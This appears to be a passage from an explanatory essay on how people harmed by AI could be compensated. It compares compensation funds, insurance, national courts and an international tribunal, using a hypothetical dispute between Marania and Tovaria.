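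A compensation fund could pay the hospitals within months, without proof that anybody was careless. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission paid about US$52 billion for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, using a share of Iraq's oil revenue. It handled far more claims than a court could have. But the Security Council could impose this arrangement because Iraq had lost the war. A fund for AI harm would need willing contributors, and it would do little to make developers careful unless the riskier ones paid more.

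Insurance could set those prices. Treaties on nuclear accidents already make the operator of a plant liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and require it to carry insurance or similar security. But insurers need a history of losses to set a premium, and AI has a short one. They would also worry that one flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

A national court is the best place to start for most injured people, and perhaps for Marania itself. Marania's judges could hear a claim against the company without Tovaria's consent, since the damage happened in Marania. They could order the company to produce records and seize its local assets if it refused. If the company had no assets there, Marania would need courts elsewhere to enforce the judgment, and those courts might doubt that Marania's judges had been impartial. An international ruling would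 be most useful in that situation.

The last objection is that a court cannot bind a state that never joins. If Tovaria were the United States or China, an interstate case would probably be dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. Other countries could partly get around this by requiring any developer that sells to their citizens to accept the tribunal's authority over claims against it. A large group of rich countries might have enough customers to get developers to agree, but a small group would risk losing the product, and either could face tariffs from the developer's government. This approach is speculative, and it would not cover a company that has no customers in any member country.
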